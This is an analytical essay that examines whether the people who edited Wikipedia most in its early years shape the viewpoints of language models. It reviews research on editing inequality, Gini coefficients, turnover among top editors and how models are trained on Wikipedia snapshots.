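# Do Wikipedia's early heavy editors shape the viewpoints of language models?

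## The claim and the links it depends on

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia that volunteers write and maintain. Jimmy Wales and Larry Sanger launched it in English in January 2001, and it now has editions in more than 300 languages. The English edition is still the largest, with over 7 million articles. A language model is a computer program that produces text by calculating which words are likely to come next. Its developers train it on an enormous collection of writing, which nearly always includes Wikipedia. Hill and Shaw (2020), in *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History*, explain that language researchers valued Wikipedia as a dataset because humans wrote it, anyone may copy it, and it exists in hundreds of languages.

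Anyone may edit Wikipedia, but a small number of people make most of the edits. *Early Onset of Structural Inequality in the Formation of Collaborative Knowledge, Wikipedia* (Yun, Lee and Jeong, 2018) calls them supereditors. Their dominance seems to lead to a worrying claim about language models. The claim is that the people who edited most in Wikipedia's first years never lost their dominance, that their wording and choice of subjects still fill the encyclopedia, and that models learn from it, so the early concentration of editing predicts which viewpoints the models express.

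For that to hold, all of the following have to be true:

1. A few editors make most of the edits.
2. Those editors are largely the same people who were on top in the early years.
3. Their words are still in the articles.
4. Those words lean one way on disputed subjects, or the early editors left whole subjects out.
5. Later editors have not corrected the lean or filled the holes.
6. Wikipedia's text reaches the training collection in quantity.
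7. The model takes on the viewpoint, and keeps it through the further training that turns it into an assistant.

Unequal editing does not imply entrenchment, a stronger condition in which the same editors keep their high rank over time. Vice's *Nearly All of Wikipedia Is Written By Just 1 Percent* reported on a study by Sorin Matei and Brian Britt, who call Wikipedia an "adhocracy", meaning a stable hierarchy in which individuals still move up and down a good deal. Editing on a wiki like that could be just as unequal every year even if the top editors changed.

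Nor does a huge number of edits imply a huge number of surviving sentences. Steven Pruitt has edited the English Wikipedia more than anyone else, over 6 million times, according to 爱范儿's *全世界最强的AI，都在“抄”这群普通人的作业* (2026), a Chinese article whose title means roughly "The world's strongest AIs are all copying these ordinary people's homework". Pruitt has created more than 30,000 articles, but now mostly checks citations, fixes grammar, clears out stale information and sorts pages into categories. It is hard to see what viewpoint a corrected date could pass on to a model. (Pruitt also made his first edit in 2004, three years after the launch, so whether he counts as "early" at all depends on where one draws the line.)

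The claim depends on seven links, and it can be improbable even if each link is probable. If each had an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance that all seven held would be 0.8⁷, or about 21 percent. The 80 percent is invented, but anyone who finds each link "probably true" still has reason to doubt the conclusion. The links can also hold only in part. If half of the early wording survives and later editors have softened its lean by half, much less of the original lean is left to reach a model.

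A model's slant on some dispute is also very weak evidence of influence from the editors of 2002, because the slant could have come from newspapers, forums, Wikipedia editors who arrived last year, or the company that trained the model. Nobody appears to have tested all seven links together on the same articles and the same model.

### Where the claim comes from

Yun and colleagues supplied the first half of the claim. Extending their own 2016 work on the English Wikipedia, they analysed the edit histories of 863 projects of the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, and argued that a "supereditors' oligopoly" formed early in such projects and has lasted. They counted edits, editors, articles and bytes, but did not examine whether the articles were slanted. They cited other researchers' reports of biased narration and suggested that a loss of diversity among editors may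 make the bias worse. Their argument does not involve language models.

The second half of the claim came from the press. Sixteen years after Wikipedia's launch, Vice warned that a shrinking and mostly male body of editors was skewing the encyclopedia toward topics for Western, male audiences, and that the same biases could crop up in AI systems trained on it. This worry was about Wikipedia's editors in general and did not depend on the heaviest editors having been there from the start. The claim about early supereditors and language models combines two arguments that were made separately.

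US politicians have since taken up a similar claim about more recent editing. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Wasserman Schultz (2025), 23 members of the US House of Representatives cited a report by the Anti-Defamation League, a group that campaigns against antisemitism. The report accused about 30 editors of making more than 1.5 million edits over ten years to distort articles related to Israel. The signatories described Wikipedia as a key source for language models. Even if this allegation is entirely correct, it concerns the past decade, so it would support the idea that prolific editors can slant articles but not that early ones did. A few months later, the House Oversight Committee announced a separate inquiry in *Comer and Mace Investigate Efforts to Manipulate Information on Wikipedia* (2025), also citing AI chatbots' increasing reliance on the site.

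### How editing works

Readers can edit most Wikipedia articles, and the software keeps every earlier version. According to Wikipedia's help page on page history, each page's public record lists the date and time of every edit, the editor's username or IP address, and the editor's short summary. Researchers can therefore compare successive versions and work out who first added each word. Surviving text here means the words still in an article at a given date, each credited to the editor who first added it.

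Other editors may reject a change by reverting it, which restores all or part of the page to an earlier state. Wikipedia's help page on reverting describes the main tools. "Undo" removes a chosen edit while trying to keep later ones. "Rollback", which only administrators and approved editors have, removes the last editor's most recent consecutive edits with one click. A "three-revert rule" limits how often one person may revert a page. Editors can also add articles to a watchlist to be notified of changes.

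Reverting matters for the claim because it lets editors influence an article without writing anything. An editor who reverts other people's changes for years might preserve an article's original wording without contributing any words. That work would show up in a count of edits but not in a count of surviving words. Someone who writes one long article and leaves would have few edits but could have many surviving words.

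Three content policies together govern what may go into an English Wikipedia article. "Verifiability" requires that readers can check material against published sources, "no original research" keeps out editors' own theories and findings, and "neutral point of view" requires articles to present the significant published views in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources. The neutrality policy explicitly rules out weighting a view by how common it is among editors. So a supereditor who follows the rules can't just write down an opinion, but editors still have to make many judgements, such as which sources are reliable, how much space a minority view deserves, and whether to call a group "militants" or "fighters". McDowell and Vetter's *Wikipedia and the Representation of Reality* (2022) is largely about these judgements, and in particular about how Wikipedia's written policy differs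 from the unspoken norms its editors follow in practice.

Editors who disagree are supposed to discuss it on the article's talk page until they reach a consensus. The English Wikipedia also has about 800 administrators, who can delete pages, protect pages against editing and block accounts. Other editors choose them in what is basically a vote, and a candidate with more than 75 percent support normally succeeds. Becoming an administrator was once far easier, which might have favoured people who arrived early. Wales appointed the first administrators in 2001, and in the early years a candidate had to show little more than basic good sense. However, administrators have no official extra say over content. The elected Arbitration Committee, the last resort in disputes, rules on how editors behave but declines to rule on which view an article should take.

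*Grokipedia*, an essay from Trinity College Dublin, grants that Wikipedia has biases but argues that edit histories, talk pages and warning labels make them visible and correctable. If that is right, the chain breaks at the fifth link. But an old bias could survive through path dependence, meaning that the later state of an article depends on what happened to come first. Later editors may polish an early draft for twenty years without rethinking its structure. Hill and Shaw also say that several studies, some of them their own, undermine the common belief that Wikipedia has no entrenched early leaders. Such leaders might well defend early wording, though their presence doesn't show that the wording itself is entrenched.

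### Slant and coverage gaps

An early editor could leave a slant or a coverage gap in Wikipedia. A slant is a measurable lean in how a text frames a disputed subject, for example by using loaded words, giving one side's arguments more space, or leaving out a critic. A coverage gap is a subject that has no article, or a much thinner one than comparable subjects have. Hill and Shaw summarise research that has found both. Some studies show that women and people of colour are less likely to have articles than similarly notable white men, which is a coverage gap. Others show that existing articles use terms and images that reflect gender bias, which is a slant.

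A researcher can use a slanted sentence's edit history to find out who wrote it and who defended it, but a missing article usually has no history. Some missing articles do have one, because editors had debated roughly 500,000 proposed deletions by 2019 and each debate left a record. Most subjects, though, are missing because nobody got round to writing about them, and no table of surviving words will show this. For gaps, the third link therefore depends on the omission surviving, rather than the words.

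Gaps in coverage are also harder to blame on particular editors. A subject generally needs substantial coverage in independent, reliable sources before it gets a Wikipedia article. Pruitt's example, as 爱范儿 relates it, is Fati Mariko, a singer from Niger who sold hundreds of thousands of records at home but about whom there is almost nothing online except a few performance videos. An editor who wanted to write about her would have had little to cite, so the editors of 2001 would not have caused that gap. Pruitt has set up thousands of categories for Women in Red, a project that writes missing articles about women, so at least one supereditor has put a lot of effort into reducing the gaps.

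Slant and gaps in Wikipedia's coverage would probably affect a model differently. The model can reproduce slanted phrasing, but where Wikipedia leaves something out, the model's output on that subject depends on the rest of its training text.

### How a language model is made

Developers first assemble a pretraining corpus, a very large collection of text from web pages, books, computer code and other sources. For Wikipedia, they normally use a snapshot, a copy of the site from one date. It usually contains the current text of the articles but not the edit histories or talk pages. The training text therefore doesn't show who wrote what, and a supereditor's sentence gets no more weight than a casual editor's. The snapshot includes vandalism that nobody had noticed by that date and omits sentences deleted even a day earlier.

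Software then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens before it, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. This lowers the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens) over the corpus. No step assesses whether a statement is fair. If most of the training text about an armed group calls its members "militants", the model will give "militants" a higher probability than "fighters" in similar contexts. This is the most direct way for a slant to get from an encyclopedia into a model.

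The strength of the effect depends partly on Wikipedia's mixture share, the percentage of training tokens that come from it. This share depends on more than Wikipedia's length, because developers can raise it by repeating the source several times. The more text the corpus contains from elsewhere, the more that text can dilute Wikipedia's influence.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues a passage of text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which uses example answers and judgements about which of two answers is better. This can substantially change how the model responds to a political question. It may remove a lean that came from the corpus, and may also introduce a new one unrelated to Wikipedia.

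Many assistants can also look up web pages while composing an answer. An assistant that fetches a Wikipedia article may repeat the article's slant even if its training data included no Wikipedia text. The House members' complaint that models incorporate Wikipedia's content "into their answers" could refer to either training or lookup. The claim about early editors concerns only training, which happens before the user asks a question.

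### What "predict" could mean

In its weakest sense, "predicts" means only a correlation. One could take a few thousand articles and test whether a model leans further on subjects where a handful of people dominated the article's early editing. One could run the same test across language editions. A correlation could appear even if no model had ever trained on Wikipedia, because bitterly disputed subjects may attract both a few obsessive editors and a lot of slanted writing elsewhere on the web.

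Most people probably understand the claim as causal, meaning that the model would now say something different if other people had done the early editing. Nobody can test this directly by repeating Wikipedia's early years with different editors. The later part of the chain is easier to test, because a researcher can train two models on corpora that differ only in their Wikipedia articles. Researchers have also run experiments on Wikipedia itself. Hill and Shaw describe one in which researchers improved a random selection of articles on small European cities and found that tourism rose relative to a control group. In another, improvements to a random set of articles about scientific studies tended to affect the language of later research papers. The second result suggests that Wikipedia's wording can spread into other texts, which may then enter a training corpus as separate sources.

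A forecast of models' viewpoints would use only what was known at, say, the end of 2003 to predict which way a model from 2026 leans on each of a list of subjects, and then check those predictions. To be impressive, it would have to beat a simple guess, such as that every model leans the way English-language newspapers do. Yun and colleagues forecast that "the disparity will not be resolved spontaneously", but this is about the inequality of editing, not anyone's opinions. A forecast of viewpoints could succeed without any causal effect if the early editors and today's models both reflect the outlook of English-speaking internet users. It could also fail even if the effect is real, because the early editors' influence is too faint to distinguish from everything else in the training text.

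## Measuring how unequal editing is

There is little doubt that a few editors make most of Wikipedia's edits, which is the first part of the claim and the easiest to check. *Power of the Few vs. Wisdom of the Crowd*, by Kittur, Chi and colleagues, cites a figure from Wales that 2.5 percent of registered users had made half of all edits as of December 2004. Later figures look far more extreme, such as 0.08 percent of editors making 61 percent of the edits. Much of the difference comes from which editors the researchers counted and over what period, so the figures are hard to interpret without knowing the method.

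### The Gini coefficient and the share at the top

The usual measure is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. To calculate it, sort the n editors from the fewest edits to the most, and let x_i be the number of edits by the editor in position i. Then

G = 2Σ(i·x_i) / (nΣx_i) − (n+1)/n

G is 0 if everyone makes the same number of edits. If one of n people makes all the edits, G is (n−1)/n, which is nearly 1 when n is large.

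Suppose a wiki has five editors, who have made 1, 1, 1, 2 and 95 edits. The total is 100 edits, and Σ(i·x_i) is 1 + 2 + 3 + 8 + 475 = 489, so G = 978/500 − 6/5 = 0.756. If five newcomers then make one edit each, G rises to 0.812 only because the wiki has gained people who do very little. The top editor's share has actually fallen, from 95 percent to 90.5 percent.

A Gini coefficient therefore needs a top-k share beside it, meaning the percentage of edits that come from the k most active editors. Here is how the two behave when the same small wiki changes, or when a researcher counts it differently:

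| Editors | Gini | Top editor's share |
|---|---|---|
| The original five | 0.756 | 95% |
| The five plus five newcomers with one edit each | 0.812 | 90.5% |
| Those ten, leaving out everyone with only one edit | 0.479 | 97.9% |
| The original five plus five more with identical edit counts | 0.756 | 47.5% |

The last row matters most for the claim about early editors. If a wiki doubles in size and the new half is exactly as unequal as the old half, the Gini coefficient stays the same, but the original top editor's share drops by half.

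*Wikipedia* (Ortega Soto, 2009), a doctoral thesis on the ten largest language editions, multiplies the formula above by n/(n−1), so that total inequality equals exactly 1. With this version, adding the five newcomers lowers the Gini from 0.945 to 0.903, but only because the group is so small. With a thousand copies of every editor, adding the copied newcomers raises the Gini from about 0.76 to about 0.81 under both formulas, so the choice of formula makes no practical difference for Wikipedia.

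### Whom to count, and for how long

Bots are automated accounts that do repetitive jobs such as reverting vandalism, and counting them makes editing look more concentrated. The dataset in *Teams without teams* (2026) covers about 52,000 medical articles on the English Wikipedia. Its 1,464 bot accounts were less than 0.1 percent of the editors but made 9 percent of the 11.5 million revisions. On average, each bot made about 710 revisions and each human made roughly five.

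About two-thirds of the editors of those medical articles made a single revision, and over 90 percent made five or fewer. The results therefore depend heavily on whether one-time editors are included. Leaving them out lowers the Gini and raises the top editors' share, as in the third row of the table. Some wikis also have many accounts that have never made an edit. Stuckman and Purtilo (2009), in *Measuring the Wikisphere*, calculated Ginis for 50 wikis outside Wikipedia. Most were above 0.96 with these accounts included, but the median was only a little above 0.87 without them.

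Unregistered editors are harder to count because the software records only their IP addresses. One person may use several addresses or share one with other people. Treating each address as an editor adds many apparent editors with only one or two edits, which raises the Gini. It also adds their edits to the total, which lowers the share made by the heaviest registered editors. Most researchers who calculate Ginis leave unregistered editors out.

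A Gini coefficient can be cumulative, covering all the edits each person has made since the wiki began, or per-period, covering one window such as a month. Suppose one person makes eight edits in January and two others make one each. The monthly Gini is 0.467. February has the same pattern, with two new casual editors. If the heavy editor is the same person in both months, the cumulative Gini rises to 0.6. If February's heavy editor is somebody new, the cumulative Gini stays at 0.467. A cumulative figure therefore depends on both how unequal editing is and how long people stay, whereas a monthly figure reflects only how unequal editing is.

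Ortega Soto found that cumulative Gini coefficients for registered editors up to the end of 2007 ranged from 0.926 (Japanese) to 0.956 (Dutch), with English at 0.931. Monthly coefficients were lower, settling between about 0.80 and 0.85 in all ten editions after their first two years.

Editing is also less concentrated within single articles than across the whole site, presumably because the heaviest editors spread their work over thousands of pages. Chhabra and Iyengar, in *Who Writes Wikipedia?*, analysed the 100 most-edited articles on the English Wikipedia, excluding lists, and found an average Gini of 0.61 and a high of about 0.76, for the article on the Syrian civil war. Concentration within articles may be more relevant to a claim about slant, since a slant on a dispute would appear in particular articles.

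Finally, a researcher has to decide what counts as a contribution. An edit count treats a deleted comma and three new paragraphs as equal. Counting bytes or changed words gives more weight to long changes, which raises heavy editors' share if their typical edit is long and lowers it if their typical edit is a small correction. Counting only the words that survive later edits can lower their share considerably, as Aaron Swartz suggested in 2006 after tracing most of the text of a few articles to infrequent contributors.

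### Did the elite lose its share?

Kittur and colleagues used a July 2006 copy of the English Wikipedia's full edit history, with over 58 million revisions. They defined the elite first as the 967 administrators, and then as everyone with more than 10,000 lifetime edits. The administrators' share of each month's edits peaked at 59 percent in late 2002, stayed high until 2004, and fell to 10 percent by mid-2006. The group with over 10,000 edits followed the same pattern. Their monthly edits kept rising for most of the period, but their share fell because the number of people with fewer than 100 edits grew much faster.

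The decline looks milder when measured in changed words. During 2005 the administrators' share of edits fell from about 30 percent to 10 percent, but their share of changed words stayed at around 30 percent because they were changing more words per month.

Ortega Soto disputed the idea that ordinary editors were taking over. The blog post *The elites and bourgeoisie* explains the objection that Kittur and colleagues classified editors by their lifetime totals. Someone who joined in early 2006 and edited heavily would not yet have reached 10,000 edits, so they would have counted that person as an ordinary editor. Ortega Soto instead measured each month separately and found that inequality on the English Wikipedia had been stable for four years.

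The objection is fair, and Kittur and colleagues warned that this lag affected their 2006 figures. But the lag doesn't account for a decline that began in 2004. The two findings are also compatible, as in the doubled wiki in the table, where a growing community stays just as unequal while the people who used to dominate it lose much of their share. For the claim about early editors, the falling share is more informative than the stable Gini. It is still an imperfect measure, because the group with over 10,000 edits included anyone who had reached that total by 2006, whenever they joined.

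The newest measurement, in *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues, 2026), extends Ortega Soto's result by almost two decades. It covers the English Wikipedia from January 2001 to July 2025 and excludes known bots and unregistered editors. The monthly Gini for article edits has stayed at about 0.8 since 2005. Over the same years, the share of edits made by the most active 1 percent of each month's editors has grown. That 1 percent is also fewer people than it used to be, because the number of active editors has fallen far below its peak.

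The highest monthly figure Reeves and colleagues found, about 0.94 in 2002, could reflect an extreme early elite, but it could also be partly a software artefact. *Editorial Trajectories in Wikipedia Reflect Underlying Hyperlink Structure* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that in February 2002 an automated "Conversion script" reset timestamps on articles across the site during a change of software. If that account was missing from the lists of bots that Reeves and colleagues used, it would have looked like one extremely active editor. They don't discuss the possibility, so this is a guess.

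### How few is "a few"?

The most quoted figure comes from Matei and Britt, who analysed the 250 million edits of Wikipedia's first ten years and found that about 1 percent of editors had produced 77 percent of the content. The 1 percent is a share of everyone who edited during that decade, most of whom had long since left, and the 77 percent is a share of all content, not of new articles. The figures therefore don't support Vice's conclusion that about 1,300 people were creating over three-quarters of the new articles posted each day, which it reached by applying them to the roughly 132,000 registered editors active in a recent month.

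A more recent figure comes from Seo and colleagues, who used a copy of the English Wikipedia from January 2025. Editors with at least 1,000 edits made up 0.08 percent of all editors and had made 61 percent of the edits to articles. This is hard to compare with Matei and Britt's result, which sounds much less extreme, because Seo and colleagues deliberately kept bots in and probably counted every IP address as an editor. They had about 52,000 heavy editors, which would be 0.08 percent of around 65 million. The absolute number is more useful, because 52,000 is far too many people to share one outlook merely because they all edit a lot.

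Editing is unequal in other languages as well as English. *Global Patterns of Knowledge* (2025) covers articles on science, cooking, conspiracy theories and controversies in more than 150 language editions, with bots excluded. A small group of editors dominates each of the four subjects.

### The shape of the distribution

Researchers have often described wiki editing with a power law, in which the number of people who make x edits is proportional to x^−α. If α is 2, for example, a quarter as many people make 200 edits as make 100. The same ratio applies each time the number of edits doubles, so a power law allows for a few people with extremely high totals. A truncated power law multiplies this by a second factor, e^−λx, which barely changes the predicted number of casual editors but reduces the predicted number of people with the highest totals.

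Tenorio-Fornés, Arroyo and Hassan (2022), in *Participation in wiki communities*, tested five candidate distributions on 6,676 wikis from Fandom, a large wiki-hosting site. Each wiki had at least 100 registered contributors, and the researchers removed bots and unregistered editors. For every pair of distributions, they calculated which one made the observed edit counts more probable and whether the difference was bigger than chance would produce. The plain power law fitted significantly worse than at least one other distribution in 42 percent of the wikis, compared with under 3 percent for the truncated power law. But the truncated power law fitted significantly better than all four others in only 9 percent of the wikis, because several distributions often fitted about equally well.

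Stuckman and Purtilo had earlier found that a plain power law was an acceptable fit for 40 of their 50 wikis. This doesn't really contradict Tenorio-Fornés and colleagues, who couldn't rule out a plain power law for 83 percent of their wikis when they tested it alone. It looked poor only when compared with the alternatives. None of these wikis is a Wikipedia, but Ortega Soto found that a similar curve, with a fixed upper limit, fitted the ten largest Wikipedias.

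The truncation means the heaviest editors are somewhat fewer and less prolific than a simple power law would predict. Possible reasons include burnout, barriers to joining the core, and limited time.

Ortega Soto went further and concluded from the curve that editing follows "preferential attachment", in which those who already have more gain more. This would give early editors a lasting advantage, which the claim depends on. But Ortega Soto acknowledges in the thesis that several different processes can produce the same kind of curve. Tenorio-Fornés and colleagues add that a very unequal lifetime total could be the sum of many years in which editing was more equal. Telling these explanations apart would require following individual editors over time.

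### What heavy editors spend their edits on

Chhabra and Iyengar looked closely at one article, the English Wikipedia's biography of George W. Bush, and compared its most active 1 percent of editors with the people who had edited it only once. The first group was 146 people with 13,999 revisions between them, and the second was 7,315 people with one each. They then picked out the revisions that added no new content:

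| Type of revision | Most active 1% | One-time editors |
|---|---|---|
| Only removed content | 26.5% | 11.2% |
| Only moved content around | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| Only changed formatting or links | 28.8% | 22.4% |
| Total | 60.6% | 38.3% |

About three-fifths of the heavy editors' revisions were upkeep, so counting them as authorship would greatly overstate how much of the article those editors wrote. The person who had contributed the most surviving words to the article had edited it only once.

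One heavily contested biography is weak evidence about the whole encyclopedia. The ranking also counts only edits to that article, so a supereditor with a million edits elsewhere who edited the Bush page once would count as a one-time editor. Some of the "one-time" contributors may therefore be the heavy editors the claim is about.

By contrast, Kittur and colleagues found that across the whole English Wikipedia up to 2006, people with over 10,000 edits added 1.81 words for every word they removed. People with fewer than 100 edits added only 0.86, so they removed more text than they added. Vandalism probably explains part of the difference, since a vandal who blanks a long article removes thousands of words in one edit. In the 100 articles Chhabra and Iyengar studied, the least active 90 percent of editors made 85 percent of such mass deletions. The period may matter too, because Wikipedia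 still had many articles left to write in 2006.

Edit counts probably overstate how much heavy editors write, though it's unclear from a single article by how much. But upkeep, like reverting, can affect an article's slant, since Chhabra and Iyengar's method would count even the deletion of a critic's argument as upkeep.

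## Testing whether the early heavy editors kept their position

Yun and colleagues have the strongest evidence that early heavy editors kept their position, but it is indirect. They found that editing became unequal early and stayed unequal, and that people who edit a lot in one period tend to edit a lot in the next. They did not check where the top editors of 2001 or 2002 ranked ten years later.

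Editing can remain unequal after the early heavy editors leave, and the rules they wrote can remain in force. Unequal editing, the rules and the editors' own continued presence therefore need separate evidence, and only the last matters directly for the second link in the claim.

### What Yun, Lee and Jeong found

Yun and colleagues studied every edit to 863 Wikimedia projects between 15 January 2001 and 5 March 2016. Only 273 of the projects are Wikipedias, according to the study's supplement. The others include 172 dictionaries, 121 textbook collections and 77 miscellaneous projects, some of which nobody can edit any more. The English Wikipedia had 654 million edits by March 2016, and the smallest project had 14.

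A project's age is a poor guide to its size, so Yun and colleagues compared projects after the same number of edits rather than the same number of days. The cumulative Gini, which measures inequality in editors' lifetime totals, rose quickly, passed 0.8 by about 10,000 edits and stayed high. They also calculated a separate Gini for each successive window of 10,000 edits. This fell as the projects grew, meaning that the editing within each window became more equal.

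To connect the two results, they checked whether the same people kept their rank. Of the editors in the top tenth during the 10,000 edits just before a project's one-millionth, 58.1 percent were also in the top tenth during the next 10,000. Only about 10 percent would have stayed there if the ranks had been reshuffled at random, so the top editors did tend to keep their position. Of all the editors above the bottom tenth, only 32.6 percent stayed above it. A wider band should be easier to stay in, but the lower figure would make sense if editors who didn't come back were counted as having lost their place, because most casual editors don't come back.

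Finally, they correlated each editor's number of edits in one time window with the same editor's number in the next, using windows of many lengths. Early in a project's life, the correlations were high at every length. Later, they stayed above about 0.7 only for long windows. This is roughly what one would expect of a busy wiki, where who is online during any short period is partly luck, but committed editors still edit more than others over a long one.

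Yun and colleagues also found high inequality in patents and academic papers, where the Gini coefficients rose more gradually than on wikis but reached about 0.8 in the countries with the most output. A Gini that high does not show that the same scientists have dominated a field such as physics since 1996.

### A high Gini can survive complete turnover

A cumulative Gini carries the past forward, because the edits of people who have left still count. Suppose ten people edit a new wiki. One makes 91 edits and the others make one each, which gives a Gini of 0.81. Here are three things that could happen over the next 100 edits:

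| Second period | Second-period Gini | Cumulative Gini | First heavy editor's share of all edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same ten people make the same numbers of edits again | 0.81 | 0.81 | 91% |
| All ten leave, and ten new people repeat the pattern | 0.81 | 0.81 | 45.5% |
| All ten leave, and ten new people make ten edits each | 0 | 0.61 | 45.5% |

The cumulative Gini is 0.81 whether all the early editors stay or all of them leave. Even if the newcomers share the work equally, it only falls to 0.61. A cumulative Gini above 0.8 is therefore no evidence that the early editors are still there. That evidence has to come from the ranks and the correlations.

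### Ten thousand edits can take two hours

The 58.1 percent figure covers a much shorter time than it seems to. Matei, Abu Jabal and Bertino (2018) report in *Social-collaborative determinants of content quality in online knowledge production systems* that the English Wikipedia had a median of 800,418 revisions a week between 2001 and 2016. At that rate, 10,000 edits take about two hours, so someone who stays in the top tenth from one window to the next may still be in the same editing session.

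The window Yun and colleagues describe came just before the one-millionth edit, when even the English Wikipedia was edited much more slowly. One million edits is about 0.15 percent of the total the English Wikipedia had reached by March 2016, so the figure there describes people keeping their rank over a short period near the beginning. On a small wiki, 10,000 edits might take months, so the same percentage would be more impressive.

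A high rate of staying over one window also doesn't imply a high rate over many. If 58.1 percent of the top tenth stayed each time, and nobody who dropped out ever returned, 0.581¹⁰ or about 0.4 percent of them would be left after ten windows. The real share must be higher, since people do return and some are far more committed than others, but it has to be measured because it can't be calculated from the one-window figure.

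The fall in the per-period Gini could also be partly a result of defining each period by a number of edits. As a wiki gets busier, 10,000 edits take less time, and nobody working by hand can make thousands of edits in two hours, so the heaviest editors' totals are capped. Any window defined by a number of edits has this problem, so it isn't ruled out by Yun and colleagues' report that changing the size of the window made no meaningful difference. Reeves and colleagues used a window of one calendar month and found no such fall on the English Wikipedia after 2005.

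The correlations over long windows are better evidence that people stay, but they compare each window only with the next, so even a "long-term" correlation does not compare a wiki's first year with its fifteenth. One extreme account can also produce a high correlation. Suppose a bot makes 100 edits in each of two windows. Two people make ten edits each in the first window and then leave, and two new people make ten each in the second. The correlation is 0.97, even though every human editor has changed. Yun and colleagues don't mention removing bots, and these correlations can't distinguish a bot that runs for years from an entrenched supereditor.

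Unregistered editors create the opposite problem, because a person whose IP address changes looks like one editor leaving and another arriving. In *Intellectual interchanges in the history of the massive online open-editing encyclopedia, Wikipedia*, an earlier paper on the English Wikipedia alone, Yun, Lee and Jeong (2015) counted each IP address as an editor. IP addresses were 83.9 percent of the editors but made only 22.5 percent of the edits. The problem probably matters little for the top editors, because most heavy editors log in.

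### A model of how supereditors arise

Yun and colleagues also built a simulation to see whether a few simple habits could produce the pattern they had found. It begins with one agent, which stands for an editor. At each step a new agent joins with a small probability and makes an edit. The program then picks an existing agent at random, and that agent edits with probability

P = min{1, N_i(t − t_b)^(−k) [1 + e^(−(t − t_e)/τ)]}

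N_i is the number of edits the agent has already made, so agents who have edited a lot are more likely to edit again. The time since the agent's first edit is t − t_b, and raising it to the power −k makes motivation fade with age, faster for larger k. The time since the agent's latest edit is t − t_e, and the term in square brackets gives a temporary boost after each edit, which wears off over a time set by τ. The "min" keeps the probability from going above 1. An agent who declines to edit when P is below 0.01 leaves for good.

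With k = 0.8, the fading term for an agent who joined 10,000 steps ago and hasn't edited recently is 10,000^(−0.8), or about 0.00063. P is about 6 percent if the agent has made 100 edits. If the agent has made only one, P is about 0.06 percent, and the agent will leave the next time the program picks them and they decline.

The simulation behaved most like the real projects when k was about 0.8, and a simplified case helps explain why. If an agent has edited in a constant fraction f of the steps since joining, then without the temporary boost, P is f multiplied by the agent's age to the power 1 − k. When k is 0.8, an age of 100,000 steps multiplies f by 10, so habit raises P more than fading lowers it, and the most committed agents stay. When k is 1.2, the same age divides f by 10, and even committed agents eventually give up. Yun and colleagues found that the Gini never got close to 1 when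 k was about 1 or more. When k was much smaller than 0.8, inequality grew more slowly, presumably because casual agents kept editing too.

They found that τ hardly mattered. (The formula and the settings don't quite match here. They describe an infinite τ as meaning no temporary boost, but in the formula as printed it would make the boost permanent. Perhaps the program multiplied by τ where the formula divides by it.)

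With k at 0.8, the model reproduces the later history of the projects fairly well. The cumulative Gini stays high, the per-period Gini falls after about 100,000 edits, and the correlations fade for short windows but not for long ones. *Insights from the Wikipedia Contest (IEEE Contest for Data Mining 2011)* (2014), an independent source, also supports the basic premise. It describes an attempt to forecast how much individual editors would edit, in which multiplying each person's past edits by a fraction "went a long way". This is much like habit combined with fading.

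The model fits the data poorly at the beginning. Its cumulative Gini takes about 100,000 edits to reach the high level, compared with 10,000 in the data, though Yun and colleagues warn that the two timescales aren't identical. Its per-period Gini also differs from the real one before 100,000 edits. The number of agents grows far too fast as well. Up to 200,000 edits, it roughly quadruples each time the number of edits doubles, whereas among the real projects, one with twice as many edits as another has only about 1.6 times as many editors.

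Yun and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model leaving out how real projects start. A new language edition first goes through a proposal and an "incubator" that few people use. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the model is least reliable for the period when the early supereditors would have established themselves.

The model's agents also never talk, argue or revert each other, and they all follow the same rule. Yun and colleagues conclude that an oligopoly can form without social pressure. If so, unequal editing alone doesn't show that early editors kept others out. But the model doesn't establish that Wikipedia's inequality arose without social pressure.

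### How fast the top editors change

Sorin Matei's figures suggest that the top editors change quickly. According to Vice, Matei said that roughly 40 percent of the top 1 percent drop out about every five weeks, which would leave 60 percent. But *Wikipedia Study Reveals a Surprising Stat About Who Edits It* (Scott, 2017) reported that only 40 percent remained from month to month. Both articles draw on interviews with Matei about the same book, so one of the reporters may have confused the share who left with the share who stayed.

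The academic paper fits Scott's version better. Matei and colleagues calculated "elite stickiness", the share of each week's top 1 percent of registered English Wikipedia editors who had also been in the top 1 percent the week before. They ranked editors by how much text they had changed instead of by number of edits. Stickiness fluctuated widely in the first three years, then tended to rise, from under 40 percent to as high as 50 percent in 2016.

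So at least half of the top group usually changed from one week to the next. Over the whole period, the top 1 percent produced 87 percent of the content, up from the 77 percent Matei and Britt found for the first decade. Matei and colleagues attribute the increase to the extra years, though they had also changed how they measured contributions. Either way, contributions stayed extremely unequal while many of the top contributors changed. Matei calls this "a leadership that cycles" in *Results of Wikipedia study may surprise* (2017), a Purdue University press release, and compares it to the Tour de France, where one group leads for a time and then falls back as another takes over.

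However, weekly turnover exaggerates how many people leave for good. A median week had about 43,500 registered editors, so the top 1 percent was about 435 people. Someone who edits intensely every other week would drop out of that group 26 times a year and could still be one of Wikipedia's most influential editors twenty years later. The top 1 percent in any week must also include people who were unusually busy only that week. Matei's turnover figures are a good reason to doubt that the same people are always on top, but they can't rule out a small core who keep coming back.

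The rise in stickiness is some evidence of entrenchment. It wasn't inevitable, since Matei and colleagues found that stickiness fell from over 50 percent to under 40 percent on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. But stickiness only measures whether people keep their place from week to week, so a stickier elite in 2016 could consist of people who joined in 2008 rather than at the start.

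The limited evidence about the early editors themselves mostly counts against the claim. Kittur and colleagues found that the people who were administrators by 2006 had lost most of their share of the edits by then. According to Scott, Justin Knapp, who in 2012 became the first person to make a million edits, started only in 2005, so Knapp reached that total before everyone who had a four-year head start. Steven Pruitt, another of the most famous supereditors, also missed the first years, starting in 2004. Two people prove little, but they show that latecomers could become top editors.

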